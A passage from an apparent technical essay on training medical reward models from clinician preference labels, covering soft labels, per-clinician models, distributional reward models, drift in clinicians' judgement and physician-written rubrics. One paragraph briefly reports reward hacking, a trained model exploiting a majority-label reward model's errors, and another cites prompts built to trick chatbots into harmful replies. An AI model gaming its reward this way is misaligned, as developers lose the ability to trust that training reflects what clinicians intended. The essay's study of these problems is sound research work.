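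If a colleague who prefers B replaces one of the two physicians who chose A, the vote becomes one to two and the gap becomes −0.69. When a question divides the profession evenly, replacing a random member of a two-to-one panel with a random colleague reverses the gap's sign one time in three. Reinforcement learning magnifies the effect when the penalty β is small. With β at 0.1, a model that started out undecided could end up favouring B by 1,024 to 1 instead of favouring A by the same ratio. A reward model learns from many pairs at once, which dampens the effect of a single swap. But if the same three clinicians judge every pair, one replacement can reverse the labels on all the pairs that pose the same choice.

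Soft labels don't solve this problem, because three votes are weak evidence of what the profession thinks. They also treat a mistake as a difference of opinion. If one of three clinicians overlooks a dangerous dose and votes for the answer containing it, the reward model learns that this answer should be preferred a third of the time.

Soft labels still seem better than majority labels for training. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on general-purpose data with several votes per pair. In one comparison, soft and majority labels gave nearly the same accuracy on new preferences, 59.2% and 59.5%. But cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.73 with soft labels and 1.25 with majority labels. Always answering 50% would give 0.69, so both models' probabilities were worse than that baseline, and the majority-label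 model's were much worse. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained also quickly learned to exploit the majority-label reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

### Models with an effect for each clinician

A statistical model can also include terms for the person who gave each label. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this for MENTAT, a set of 203 questions about everyday psychiatric practice in the United States. Nine American clinicians wrote and annotated the questions without help from a language model. Questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one right answer, and the writers settled disputes about them by debate. Reasonable psychiatrists can differ on the other 57 questions, which concern triage, such as whether to admit someone involuntarily, and documentation, such as how to summarise a long intake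 report.

Eight experts rated each of the five options for the 57 questions separately, on a slider from 0 to 100, because several options could be valid. They produced 657 annotations, an average of 11.5 per question, so some experts must have rated the same question more than once. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8. Lamparth and colleagues kept the questions with low agreement because they wanted to capture ambiguity.

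They turned each set of ratings into comparisons. If an expert gave one option a higher score than another, that counted as a win, and equal scores counted as nothing. A 51 against a 50 therefore counts as much as a 100 against a 0. They then fitted this version of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(clinician a prefers option i to option j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ + α(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The β values are the options' scores and are the same for all experts, while each expert has their own slope α and offset γ. If two options differ by 1, an expert with a slope of 2 prefers the better one 88% of the time and an expert with a slope of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The offset is harder to interpret. In sport, such a term can represent home advantage, but there is no equivalent when an expert compares two options. With an offset of 1 and two equally good options, the formula gives each a 73% chance of beating the other,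 although the two chances should add up to 100%.

Lamparth and colleagues say that most variation between the experts is legitimate, yet their model can't represent two experts with different rankings. They restrict the slope to between 0.5 and 2. Because it is always positive, the experts differ only in how sharply they separate the options. The model treats an expert with the opposite view as noise, which brings the scores closer together. The final step drops α and γ and converts the shared scores into five probabilities that add up to 1. These show how strongly the group as a whole favours each option, but not whether the group contains two camps.

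Most questions also had one or two options that were plainly wrong, such as an incorrect billing code or a breach of clinical procedure. One expert identified these, and the researchers set their probabilities to zero and rescaled the rest. If the probabilities were 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 and the third option was wrong, the others would become 0.47, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.06. In most cases the wrong option's probability was already below the 0.20 expected by chance. In the rest, the group had given it more support than that, and a single expert overruled them.

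The researchers then tested 21 language models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025. Average accuracy was 77% on diagnosis and 74% on treatment, but 51% on triage and 44% on documentation. The researchers conclude that models struggle with ambiguous tasks. They may be right, but accuracy scoring counts only one option per question as correct, so a model gets no credit for choosing another option that many psychiatrists would defend. Scoring the models against the published probabilities would be fairer.

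To preserve clinicians' different rankings, the developer needs a richer model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few shared reward functions and gives each annotator a set of weights over them. One function might reward early warnings and another a calm tone, with different weights for the emergency physician and the headache specialist. The training data must identify which clinician gave each label and include enough labels from each clinician to estimate their weights. The developer must also decide whose weights to use when a patient asks a question, because the statistics can't determine this.

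### What one averaged reward learns from a mixed pool

Most reward models have no terms for individual clinicians. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a clinician's outlook. They proved that, when the training pairs are chosen at random, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of being preferred to another answer.

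This can produce odd results. Suppose 60% of clinicians rank three replies to the headache patient in this order: one that leads with warning signs, one that asks about painkillers, and one that is vague but calm. The other 40% think alarming the patient does harm, so they rank the painkiller question first, the vague reply second and the warning signs last.

| Reply | Beats warning signs | Beats painkillers | Beats vague reply | Borda count |
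|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Painkillers | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The reward model scores the painkiller reply highest, by about 0.3, although 60% of clinicians prefer the one with warning signs. If the developer had left out the vague reply, the reply with warning signs would score higher than the painkiller one. The 60% could also make their preferred reply come first by falsely claiming to prefer the vague reply to the painkiller one. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport. It is stronger in a small pool because each clinician has a larger share of the vote.

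Comparisons also don't measure how much is at stake for each side. In the paper's example, a chatbot that advises on college admissions learns to leave out information about grants for poorer students because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content. The students who need the grants lose far more than the others gain. The same could happen to a disclaimer that 70% of psychiatrists in a pool find mildly annoying and 30% think essential. Comparisons would favour leaving it out, although averaged ratings could favour keeping it.

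Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone. But they also proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model ranks answers correctly by their average value. Careless slips may come close to meeting that condition, but clinical outlooks don't, because an outlook raises the value of some answers and lowers that of others.

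### Reward models that predict a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and another divides the scale into steps and predicts a probability for each step. Training raises the probability that a random draw from the chosen answer's distribution exceeds a random draw from the rejected answer's.

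They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and withheld from the model which was which. The mean-and-variance version attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context when it was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 23% with harmlessness labels alone and 47% with both, so it detected the mixture. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one:

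| Training labels and scoring | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution over steps, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution over steps, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row ranks replies by the score near the bottom of each distribution, so a reply that some raters would condemn does badly even if most like it. Ranking by the average of each distribution did worse than an ordinary reward model, so the gain came from ranking by the low end. A medical developer could use this method to give weight to a worried minority without knowing who they are, but it also penalises a good answer that a few clinicians dislike for reasons unrelated to safety.

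A predicted spread is hard to interpret on its own because, as Fang and colleagues show, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The ranking stays the same too, but you can't tell from the numbers how many clinicians would find an answer unacceptable. Fang and colleagues resolve this by asking whether each answer passes two fixed thresholds. Suppose "acceptable" is 0 on the scale and "excellent" is 1. If 84% of clinicians call an answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it excellent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues took their threshold labels from other models, and their method did better than the alternatives even with half of those labels. Clinicians could supply these labels with two extra clicks.

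A mean and a standard deviation still describe a single peak, even when a profession is divided between two scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a small network to turn random noise into plausible scores for an answer, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. Many scores drawn this way can form two or more peaks, and the researchers found more peaks on answers where human raters disagreed more. But they trained on 569,000 rated examples and 273,000 preference pairs, and when only preferences were available, they had to invent target scores a fixed distance apart. A few clinicians with three labels per pair can't reveal two peaks, so a developer with a small pool would do better to record who gave each label and look directly for opposing groups.

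### One accountable standard or several outlooks

Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should stop forcing experts into a consensus and use methods that preserve their disagreement. They call averaged labels "arithmetic compromises" that erase the psychiatrists' clinical outlooks. Preserving disagreement also shows where the model ought to be unsure and lets the developer recombine the labels later without hiring anyone again.

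But a patient receives one reply. If the model samples from a profession divided 60 to 40, a patient who asks the same question twice has a 48% chance of getting conflicting advice, and nobody has decided that either version is right. If the advice follows a written standard from a guideline or a named panel, a hospital or regulator knows whom to question when it turns out badly. Some standards depend on the law. Lamparth and colleagues limited MENTAT to the United States because rules on involuntary commitment and on warning people at risk differ between countries, and training on a mix of these rules could teach a model to recommend something unlawful.

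A single standard can present a narrow view as settled. Guidelines contain little about tone or how much to tell a worried patient, and Jafari and colleagues point out that mental health guidelines were written for clinicians who care for someone over months, not for grading a single message. A panel can fill the gaps, but a panel of three chosen by the developer represents as narrow a range of views as three annotators do, and its decisions carry more authority.

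These arguments mostly concern different stages of the work. There is little reason to discard disagreement from the data, but someone has to choose how the finished model responds, and a published choice by a panel with varied outlooks is better than one left to the loss function. Where guidelines or law settle a question, the developer should apply them even if most annotators disagree. Where both answers are acceptable and clinicians differ only in taste, the developer may not need to choose between them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target. A developer can avoid that by labelling the pair as a tie, which trains the reward model to score the two answers equally. Where the right reply depends on the patient, the model can ask, or explain the options and let the patient choose.

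Safety should be a fixed constraint rather than one part of a score when the harm is grave and the fault is visible in the answer, as with a lethal dose or instructions for self-harm. Otherwise, an answer's other qualities can make up for the danger. If a dangerous dose loses 2 points and warmth and completeness add 3, a warm, complete answer with a dangerous dose beats a safe but curt one. Lamparth and colleagues applied a fixed constraint when they set wrong options to zero. If one inattentive clinician approves a lethal error, the constraint also keeps that approval from counting as a minority preference.

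Constraints should be few and precise. Jafari and colleagues note that a person in crisis can experience a refusal as invalidating, which is a problem for a rule that the model must refuse whenever someone mentions suicide, even though such a rule would be easy to check. Their psychiatrists disagreed most sharply about particular answers on suicide and self-harm, so calling the whole subject a safety matter wouldn't settle what the model should say. A panel could require every reply on the subject to avoid giving means of self-harm and to tell a person in immediate danger how to get help. It could leave the rest, including how directive to be, to the clinicians' preferences.

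## Detecting changes in a clinician's judgement over time

The usual ways of combining labels assume that a clinician judges in June as she did in January. Suppose a developer collects comparisons of headache answers for six months, and the share of labels favouring the answer that leads with warning signs falls from 62% to 41%. The clinicians may have grown tired, changed their standards or picked up the model's habits. Some may have left, or a new guideline may have come out. Only some of these count as drift, a systematic change over time in how a clinician, or the pool, judges comparable answers. All of them can move the same average, but they leave different traces when clinicians judge some items more than once:

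| Cause | Pattern that reveals it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary inconsistency | Reversed judgements go both ways about equally often | Collect more labels and clarify the instructions |
| Fatigue | Errors increase late in a session and fall after a break | Shorten sessions and relabel a sample of late items |
| Growing strictness or leniency | Scores on repeated items move mostly one way, whatever the topic | Recalibrate, or switch to comparisons, which cancel strictness |
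| Changing criteria | Reversals concentrate on one feature of the answers | Write the criterion down and relabel the earlier items it affects |
| Anchoring on model output | Clinicians side with the model more often when they can see its suggestion | Show the suggestion only after they have judged |
| Turnover in the pool | The average moves, but no individual's repeated judgements do | Reweight the labels to the intended mix of clinicians |
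| New medical guidance | Many clinicians change on one topic after a known date | Remove or relabel the older labels on that topic |

### How often clinicians contradict themselves

To detect any other change in a clinician's judgement, a developer has to distinguish it from momentary inconsistency, or occasion noise. The usual measure of this noise is self-agreement, how often one clinician gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. Self-agreement varies widely with the task. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that the American pathologists who reread breast biopsies for *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017) repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer, 84% of those of ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer confined to the milk ducts) and only about half of those of atypia.

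Moles and melanomas are harder to judge consistently. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* cites a study in which 187 pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 67% of the time and with one another 55% of the time. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* explains that they read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart. They disagreed with themselves about three quarters as often as with each other, close to the ratio for the Catalan radiologists who read mammograms twice. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists who twice judged whether 65 lung scans were normal gave the same verdict on 68% to 83% of them. Scoring images for AI developers seems no easier. In *Intra‐ and interobserver agreement of proposed objective transvaginal ultrasound image‐quality scoring system*, six raters graded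 the quality of 150 ultrasound images for that purpose, and their weighted kappas with themselves were 0.53 to 0.72.

If a clinician's slips are random and equally likely on every pair of answers, her self-agreement also gives the value of her labels, on the scale where a coin flip is worth 0 and a perfect judge is worth 1:

value of a label = 2 × self-agreement − 1

A label is worth 0.6 at 80% self-agreement and 0.4 at 70%, so this ten-point fall removes a third of the information in each label. High self-agreement doesn't prove that a clinician is right, because someone who always picks the longer answer will also agree with herself every time.

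The direction of the reversals helps distinguish random slips from a shifted threshold. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists changed about 4% of 4,441 verdicts from one day to the next, with 107 going from positive to negative and 73 the other way. Coin flips would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time, so the pathologists may have become slightly stricter about calling a sample positive. But the net shift was under 1% of all verdicts, and these covered only 15 samples, so a single difficult sample could account for it.

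A third reading can show when a change happened. Sultan, Bouzghar and colleagues (2015), in *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, had one reader describe 264 breast masses three times, in random order. These are the kappas between the readings:

| Feature | First and second (1 month apart) | Second and third (2 months apart) | First and third (3 months apart) |
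|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the mass | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Echo pattern | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| All features | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Sultan and colleagues suspect that the overall decline reflects memory, because a reader who still remembers an image tends to repeat the earlier description. Memory can't explain the boundary row, where agreement was very low after only a month. If the reader had only been making random slips, all three kappas in a row would be about the same. But the two later boundary readings match each other better than either matches the first, so the reader probably began to judge boundaries differently after the first reading. For margin and echo pattern, the change seems to have come between the second and third readings.

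Sultan and colleagues also trained a program to predict cancer from the descriptions, separately for each reading, and its accuracy hardly changed between readings. The program could relearn what each description meant because biopsies supplied the right answers. A reward model has no such outside check, so if the clinicians' standards change partway through, it learns a blend of the old and the new.

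### Repeated ratings of chatbot answers

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which members of the public, not clinicians, scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs, or 20%. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, reply and model were identical, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

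The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, such as greetings and thank-yous, the rater had no plausible basis for a preference. They had selected all 44 because the scores differed, so these cases don't show how often people contradict themselves on identical answers. The 20% figure also doesn't apply to clinicians, who have far more basis for a preference when they compare two replies about chest pain than when they score a greeting.

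The tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose can also be used with clinicians. Besides repeating items, a developer can reword a question without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the two answers. A clinician who reverses her choice after a swap is responding to position, and collecting more labels in the same order won't correct that. The researchers suggest that even a small set of repeats is informative, but they don't say how small it can be.

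### Fatigue within a day

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a model or a human expert should handle each case, and that adapts when the expert's accuracy changes. It cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% late in the morning. Specificity alone can't show whether the radiologists were tired or had become more cautious, but greater caution, unlike tiredness, would also have led them to catch more cancers.

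Mou and colleagues use both measured and amplified drift in their experiments. The measured drift curves come from crowd workers who each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 of 2,571 workers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second half of the session, so severe fatigue was rare. But nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. One worker's accuracy fell to about 15% halfway through and then recovered, yet this worker passed nine of ten checks. When the researchers replayed the real answers of three workers chosen for their drift, the adaptive system was 0.8 to 3.8 points more accurate than a standard one. The smallest gain could be due to chance.

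The radiologist curves have a much weaker basis. They start from an earlier study of 117,402 reports by residents, doctors still training as specialists, which measured how similar each draft was to the version a senior colleague approved. Similarity fell during the working day, rose around lunch, and recovered less towards the end of the week. Seniors also edit for style, so similarity isn't the same as accuracy. Mou and colleagues therefore kept only the shape of the curve and stretched it to run from 69.5% to 88.5% accuracy. That range came from differences between three radiologists and between five findings, not between hours of the day. They had doubled the swings before stretching the curve, but this made almost no difference because the stretching fixes the highest and lowest points.

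Even after stretching, the drift was "too small to change the deferral decision", so the researchers doubled the differences between days and multiplied the swings within each day by six, or by three for emergency-department residents. With these amplified curves, the adaptive system raised the AUC from 0.792 to 0.837 in the main test. The researchers describe the curves as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

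Drift that is too small to affect deferral can still affect training data, because every extra mistake enters the labels, while the best choice between expert and model changes only when one overtakes the other in accuracy. Tiredness does the most harm if, like haste, it pushes clinicians towards the same kind of error, or if it coincides with something the developer wants to measure. For example, if clinicians always see a new model's answers in the afternoon, they may seem to disagree more about the new model when they are only more tired.

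### Standards that change with the answers

People who grade model output often discover what they want by grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this criteria drift in a study of nine software developers who graded the output of a model that extracted names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of failure, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns. One participant gave a bad grade twice to be consistent with earlier grades. A clinician who does this will have high self-agreement even though her standard has changed.

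The study suggests that criteria may never settle, because they depend on the outputs people see, and a new model produces new outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) still treats criteria drift as normal when people score model answers. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) similarly found that subject experts revised their criteria after reading a model's output. Some themes became less prominent, perhaps because the examples narrowed the experts' attention. The paper raises the question of whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to those outputs.

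A developer can use answers from a different model to test whether a change in a clinician's judgement is lasting or a temporary reaction to the answers she has been reading. Suppose she has read 50 answers that never ask about pregnancy and begins to penalise the omission. If she also penalises it in another model's answers, and still does so a month later, she has probably learned something that her earlier labels don't reflect. The developer should then write down the criterion and ask her to relabel the earlier pairs where it could change the choice. If she stops penalising the omission when she reads other answers, relabelling would spread a temporary reaction to more of the data.

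Raters can also become stricter as they learn to notice faults. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one representative of a disability organisation rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, then rated some of them again six months later. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. The researchers examined some of the changed ratings, and in several the score fell because the rater noticed a fault they had missed the first time, such as an implausible guide dog. But the spread of scores was similar in both rounds, and a high first score has more room to fall than to rise. The average change across all repeated images would be better evidence of growing strictness than selected examples.

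Clinicians' judgements can also drift towards the model's. If clinicians see its draft or suggested score before they judge, they may adjust from that starting point instead of forming their own view. Checking how often clinicians agree with themselves or each other doesn't reveal this, because a shared starting point raises both kinds of agreement. Mou and colleagues name this bias, anchoring, as one of those that their simulated experts lack. A developer can measure it by hiding the model's suggestion on a random selection of items. With 250 items in each group, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference if clinicians agree with the model 85% of the time when they can see its suggestion and 75% when they can't.

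Clinicians can also become anchored slowly, as months of reading the model's output make its usual style seem normal. Hiding the model's suggestions won't reveal this, but the developer can give the same items to clinicians who have not worked with the model and check whether those who have are more tolerant of its style.

### New colleagues and new guidelines

The fall from 62% to 41% in the headache example could happen without any clinician changing her mind. Suppose emergency physicians favour the answer with warning signs 90% of the time and headache specialists favour it 20% of the time. If emergency physicians give 60% of the labels, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. If some of them leave and their share drops to 30%, the rate becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. A developer with a record of which clinician gave each label can see this change in the mix at once.

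Medical guidance changes too, so a label can be correct when a clinician gives it and wrong a year later. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, compared successive versions of clinical guidelines, using language models to extract and check the differences. They found 1,709 changed recommendations in 308 updates, an average of about 5.5 per update. The most common change was a new recommendation (541 cases), which can make a previously complete answer incomplete. Others altered a dose or schedule (152 cases), or the strength or certainty of the advice (149 cases). These counts don't show what share of a training set goes out of date, because many questions don't involve a changed recommendation.

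Adding new labels doesn't remove the effect of the old ones. Suppose a dataset contains 3,000 comparisons that favour an old dose and 500 later ones that favour its replacement. A reward model trained on all of them will predict that clinicians prefer the new dose only about 14% of the time. The developer has to remove or relabel the 3,000 old comparisons, and can find them only if each label is stored with its date, topic and the version of the guideline that applied.

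Putting the new guideline in the prompt helps, but models can recognise a change without fully applying it. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9% of them in its advice. The small model Qwen3-4B recognised 90.8% and fully applied 58.5%. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't significantly improve how often it fully applied the changes. The study didn't vary the models' training labels, so it can't show how much outdated labels contribute to such failures.

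Clinicians hear about a new guideline at different times, so for a few months the disagreement between those who have read it and those who haven't can look like a difference in clinical outlook. The developer can avoid this by sending every clinician the change and setting a date from which it applies.

### What to build into the labelling

Hidden repeats are items that a clinician has judged before, mixed unannounced with new work. The three readers in *Percentage density, Wolfe's and Tabár's mammographic patterns* reread 37 mammograms this way, two of the readers after three months and the third after 18 months. For monitoring, the gap between judgements should stay the same, because clinicians can agree with themselves more after a shorter gap just by remembering their earlier answers. To measure consistency in each quarter, both judgements should fall within that quarter, perhaps six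 weeks apart. A few items from the first quarter can also be repeated in every later quarter to show whether the clinician's judgements have changed.

Anchor items are a fixed set that every clinician judges in every period. The term is unrelated to anchoring on model output. Anchor items let a developer compare a new clinician with the one she replaces. They should include answers from older models, so that the developer can distinguish a change in the clinicians from a change in what they read. The developer should replace a few items at a time as clinicians come to recognise them, and retire any that a new guideline affects.

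A developer could use anchor items to correct each clinician's scores for strictness, but the correction may not work on other items. *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?* reports an attempt with 15 Swiss pathologists who estimated how many cells in a tumour were dividing. The researchers calculated a correction factor for each pathologist from three tumours and applied it to that pathologist's estimates for other tumours, but the pathologists' estimates varied as much as before. Three tumours may have been too few, or each pathologist's strictness may have differed from one tumour to the next. A developer should therefore test a correction on separate items before changing any training scores.

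The rest of the design takes little extra work. Presenting items in random order keeps particular topics or models from being concentrated at certain times of day. If the developer gives some items to two clinicians and varies the pairs, they can tell whether one clinician's judgement has shifted away from the others' or everyone's has shifted together. The developer should also record each label's time, its position in the session, and the versions of the instructions and the model.

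### What monitoring costs

Hidden repeats are the expensive part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in self-agreement from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

repeats in each period. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 = 290. At 18 minutes each, as for the nurse practitioners who judged edits to clinical notes, that is 87 hours per period, or about $21,750 at $250 an hour. At the 57 seconds that a quick comparison may take, it is less than five hours.

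Those 290 repeats can test one clinician or the average of the whole pool. Testing ten clinicians separately would take 870 hours per period. With about 190 preference labels per physician, a project like that of Lyu and colleagues can't monitor individual self-agreement this closely. Cheaper designs look for a larger change or a more specific one:

| Change to detect | Judgements per period | Extra hours at 18 minutes each |
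|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement falls from 80% to 70% | 290 | 87 |
| Self-agreement falls from 80% to 60% | 78 | 23 |
| Self-agreement falls from a known 80% to 70%, checked after every repeat | 68 on average if it has fallen, 52 if not | 20 or 16 |
| Average score on anchor items moves by 0.3 points | 56 | 17 |
| Preference for answers that lead with warning signs falls from 90% to 60% | 29 | 9 |
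| Share of labels that favour the longer answer rises from 50% to 56% | 1,080 ordinary labels | 0 |

The third row uses a sequential test. The developer keeps a running total for each clinician, adding 0.41 when she contradicts an earlier judgement and subtracting 0.13 when she repeats it. Each change is the logarithm of the result's probability at 70% self-agreement divided by its probability at 80%. If the total reaches 2.77, the developer concludes that self-agreement has fallen, and if it reaches −1.56, that it hasn't. The test needs a reliable baseline, which may have to come from the whole pool. If the developer restarts the test after every reassuring result, it will eventually produce a false alarm, so an alarm should lead to a closer look at the clinician's judgements and not to her dismissal.

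For anchor scores, the table assumes that the difference between a clinician's two scores for the same item has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This method needs fewer judgements because each item is compared with itself. The method in the last row needs no repeats, since random assignment makes the ordinary pairs comparable from one period to the next. It can't distinguish turnover among clinicians from a change in one clinician's judgement unless the developer runs it for each clinician, but it works well as a first screen. A reasonable plan is to run this kind of check on several features all the time, give every clinician a few dozen anchor items each quarter, and use hidden repeats only for clinicians whose results have changed.

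Removing the least consistent clinicians may shift the pool's standard. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts, because those raters were also more lenient about harm. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may be an artefact, since someone who scores nearly everything as extremely harmful will look consistent. Before removing any clinicians, a developer should check how the labels would change without them.

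Monitoring also produces a record of each clinician's performance, and Mou and colleagues warn that others could use it to watch individual workers. Telling clinicians at the start that some items will repeat, without saying which, keeps the test useful and gives them a chance to ask who will see the results.

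## Writing clinical standards down as rubrics and principles

A written criterion doesn't change when a clinician gets tired or leaves the project, and a new colleague can apply it on her first day. Writing criteria takes expert time, though, so many teams have a language model produce the first draft. Lyu and colleagues describe each step in *ClinAlign*. Their work involved 111 physicians and cost $15,172.80.

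### Drafting, revising and auditing a rubric

The questions came from public collections such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-5.1 selected the medical questions, and three physicians set the consensus labels by majority vote (kappa 0.47).

GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the consensus label, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. Because the draft assumes the label is correct, a wrong label can produce criteria that favour the worse answer. Wrong labels are most likely where the physicians disagreed. One physician reviewed the draft, flagged incorrect or ambiguous criteria and noted missing ones. A second physician audited the changes, and once both accepted the rubric, GPT-5.1 put it into a standard format. The physicians decided what each rubric should require, but most of the ideas probably came from the model's draft.

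Reviewers who start from a fluent draft may accept too much of it. Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeMed-R1* that clinicians left 81% of model-written questions and explanations unedited, revised 16% and removed 3%. At least two clinicians approved each of the 311,088 items that remained. If the project's 160 physicians gave all these approvals during its two months, each gave nearly 4,000 on average, or about 90 per working day. At that pace, clinicians may have left an item unedited because it was good or because they had no time to question it.

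Lyu and colleagues had first tried training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate good answers. GPT-5.1, given the official rubrics, wrote 9,000 answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions for it to copy. Qwen3-4B's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it didn't improve reliably on 2,000 other questions. They therefore used their rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, with another model, Qwen3-32B, grading each answer.

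### Condensing the rubrics into principles

Producing rubrics the same way for another 16,872 questions would have cost about $36,000, at $2.16 per question. Lyu and colleagues instead condensed the finished rubrics into 119 principles that a model can apply to new questions without a physician.

They sorted questions by urgency, by whether a follow-up question could supply missing information, by the user's expertise and by the type of task. The headache question would probably count as "conditionally emergent", meaning that its urgency depends on details the patient hasn't given. GPT-5.1 assigned each rubric to the categories it fitted. Within each category, software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, turning about 60 criteria into one. After up to three rounds of this, physicians edited the remaining criteria. They also added a category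 for surgery and other procedures, which patients often asked about but the model's groupings had under-represented.

The 7,034 rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria each, or between 49,000 and 141,000 in total, so each principle stands for hundreds of criteria. One principle for conditionally emergent questions asks for calm language, ordered next steps, and a statement of when and where to seek care, but it names no warning signs. When GPT-5.1 expands the principle into criteria for a new question, it has to supply warning signs such as a stiff neck and fever from its own knowledge. The physicians therefore mostly influence what kinds of things a good answer contains.

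GPT-5.1's instructions for summarising also affected the result. They were to "remove hedging", keep each sentence short, and write criteria that a non-expert could check. A criterion that applies "usually" or "unless she is pregnant" may lose that qualifier, and anything that takes medical training to notice is hard to express this way.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) condenses physician-written criteria from the part of HealthBench about interpreting and summarising health data into 29 principles. Two experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, about a tenth of the total, and agreed with a kappa of 0.9. A model selects the relevant principles for each question, and the reward is the average mark on those. Yang and colleagues report that models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on the original criteria. The high kappa shows that experts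 can agree on which criteria belong together, which is easier than agreeing on whether an answer meets them.

### What the physicians' revisions added

To compare the rubrics, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on each version. HealthBench Hard is a more difficult subset of HealthBench, and the last three columns come from LLMEval-Med, another medical test:

| Training signal | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Reasoning | Safety and ethics | Understanding |
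|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 49.8 |
| Draft rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 52.6 |
| Physician-revised rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.9 |
| Principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 52.6 |
| Principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 55.4 |

Qwen3-4B is a small model from 2025, and far stronger ones have come out since, so these scores are useful for comparing training methods but don't show what current models can do.

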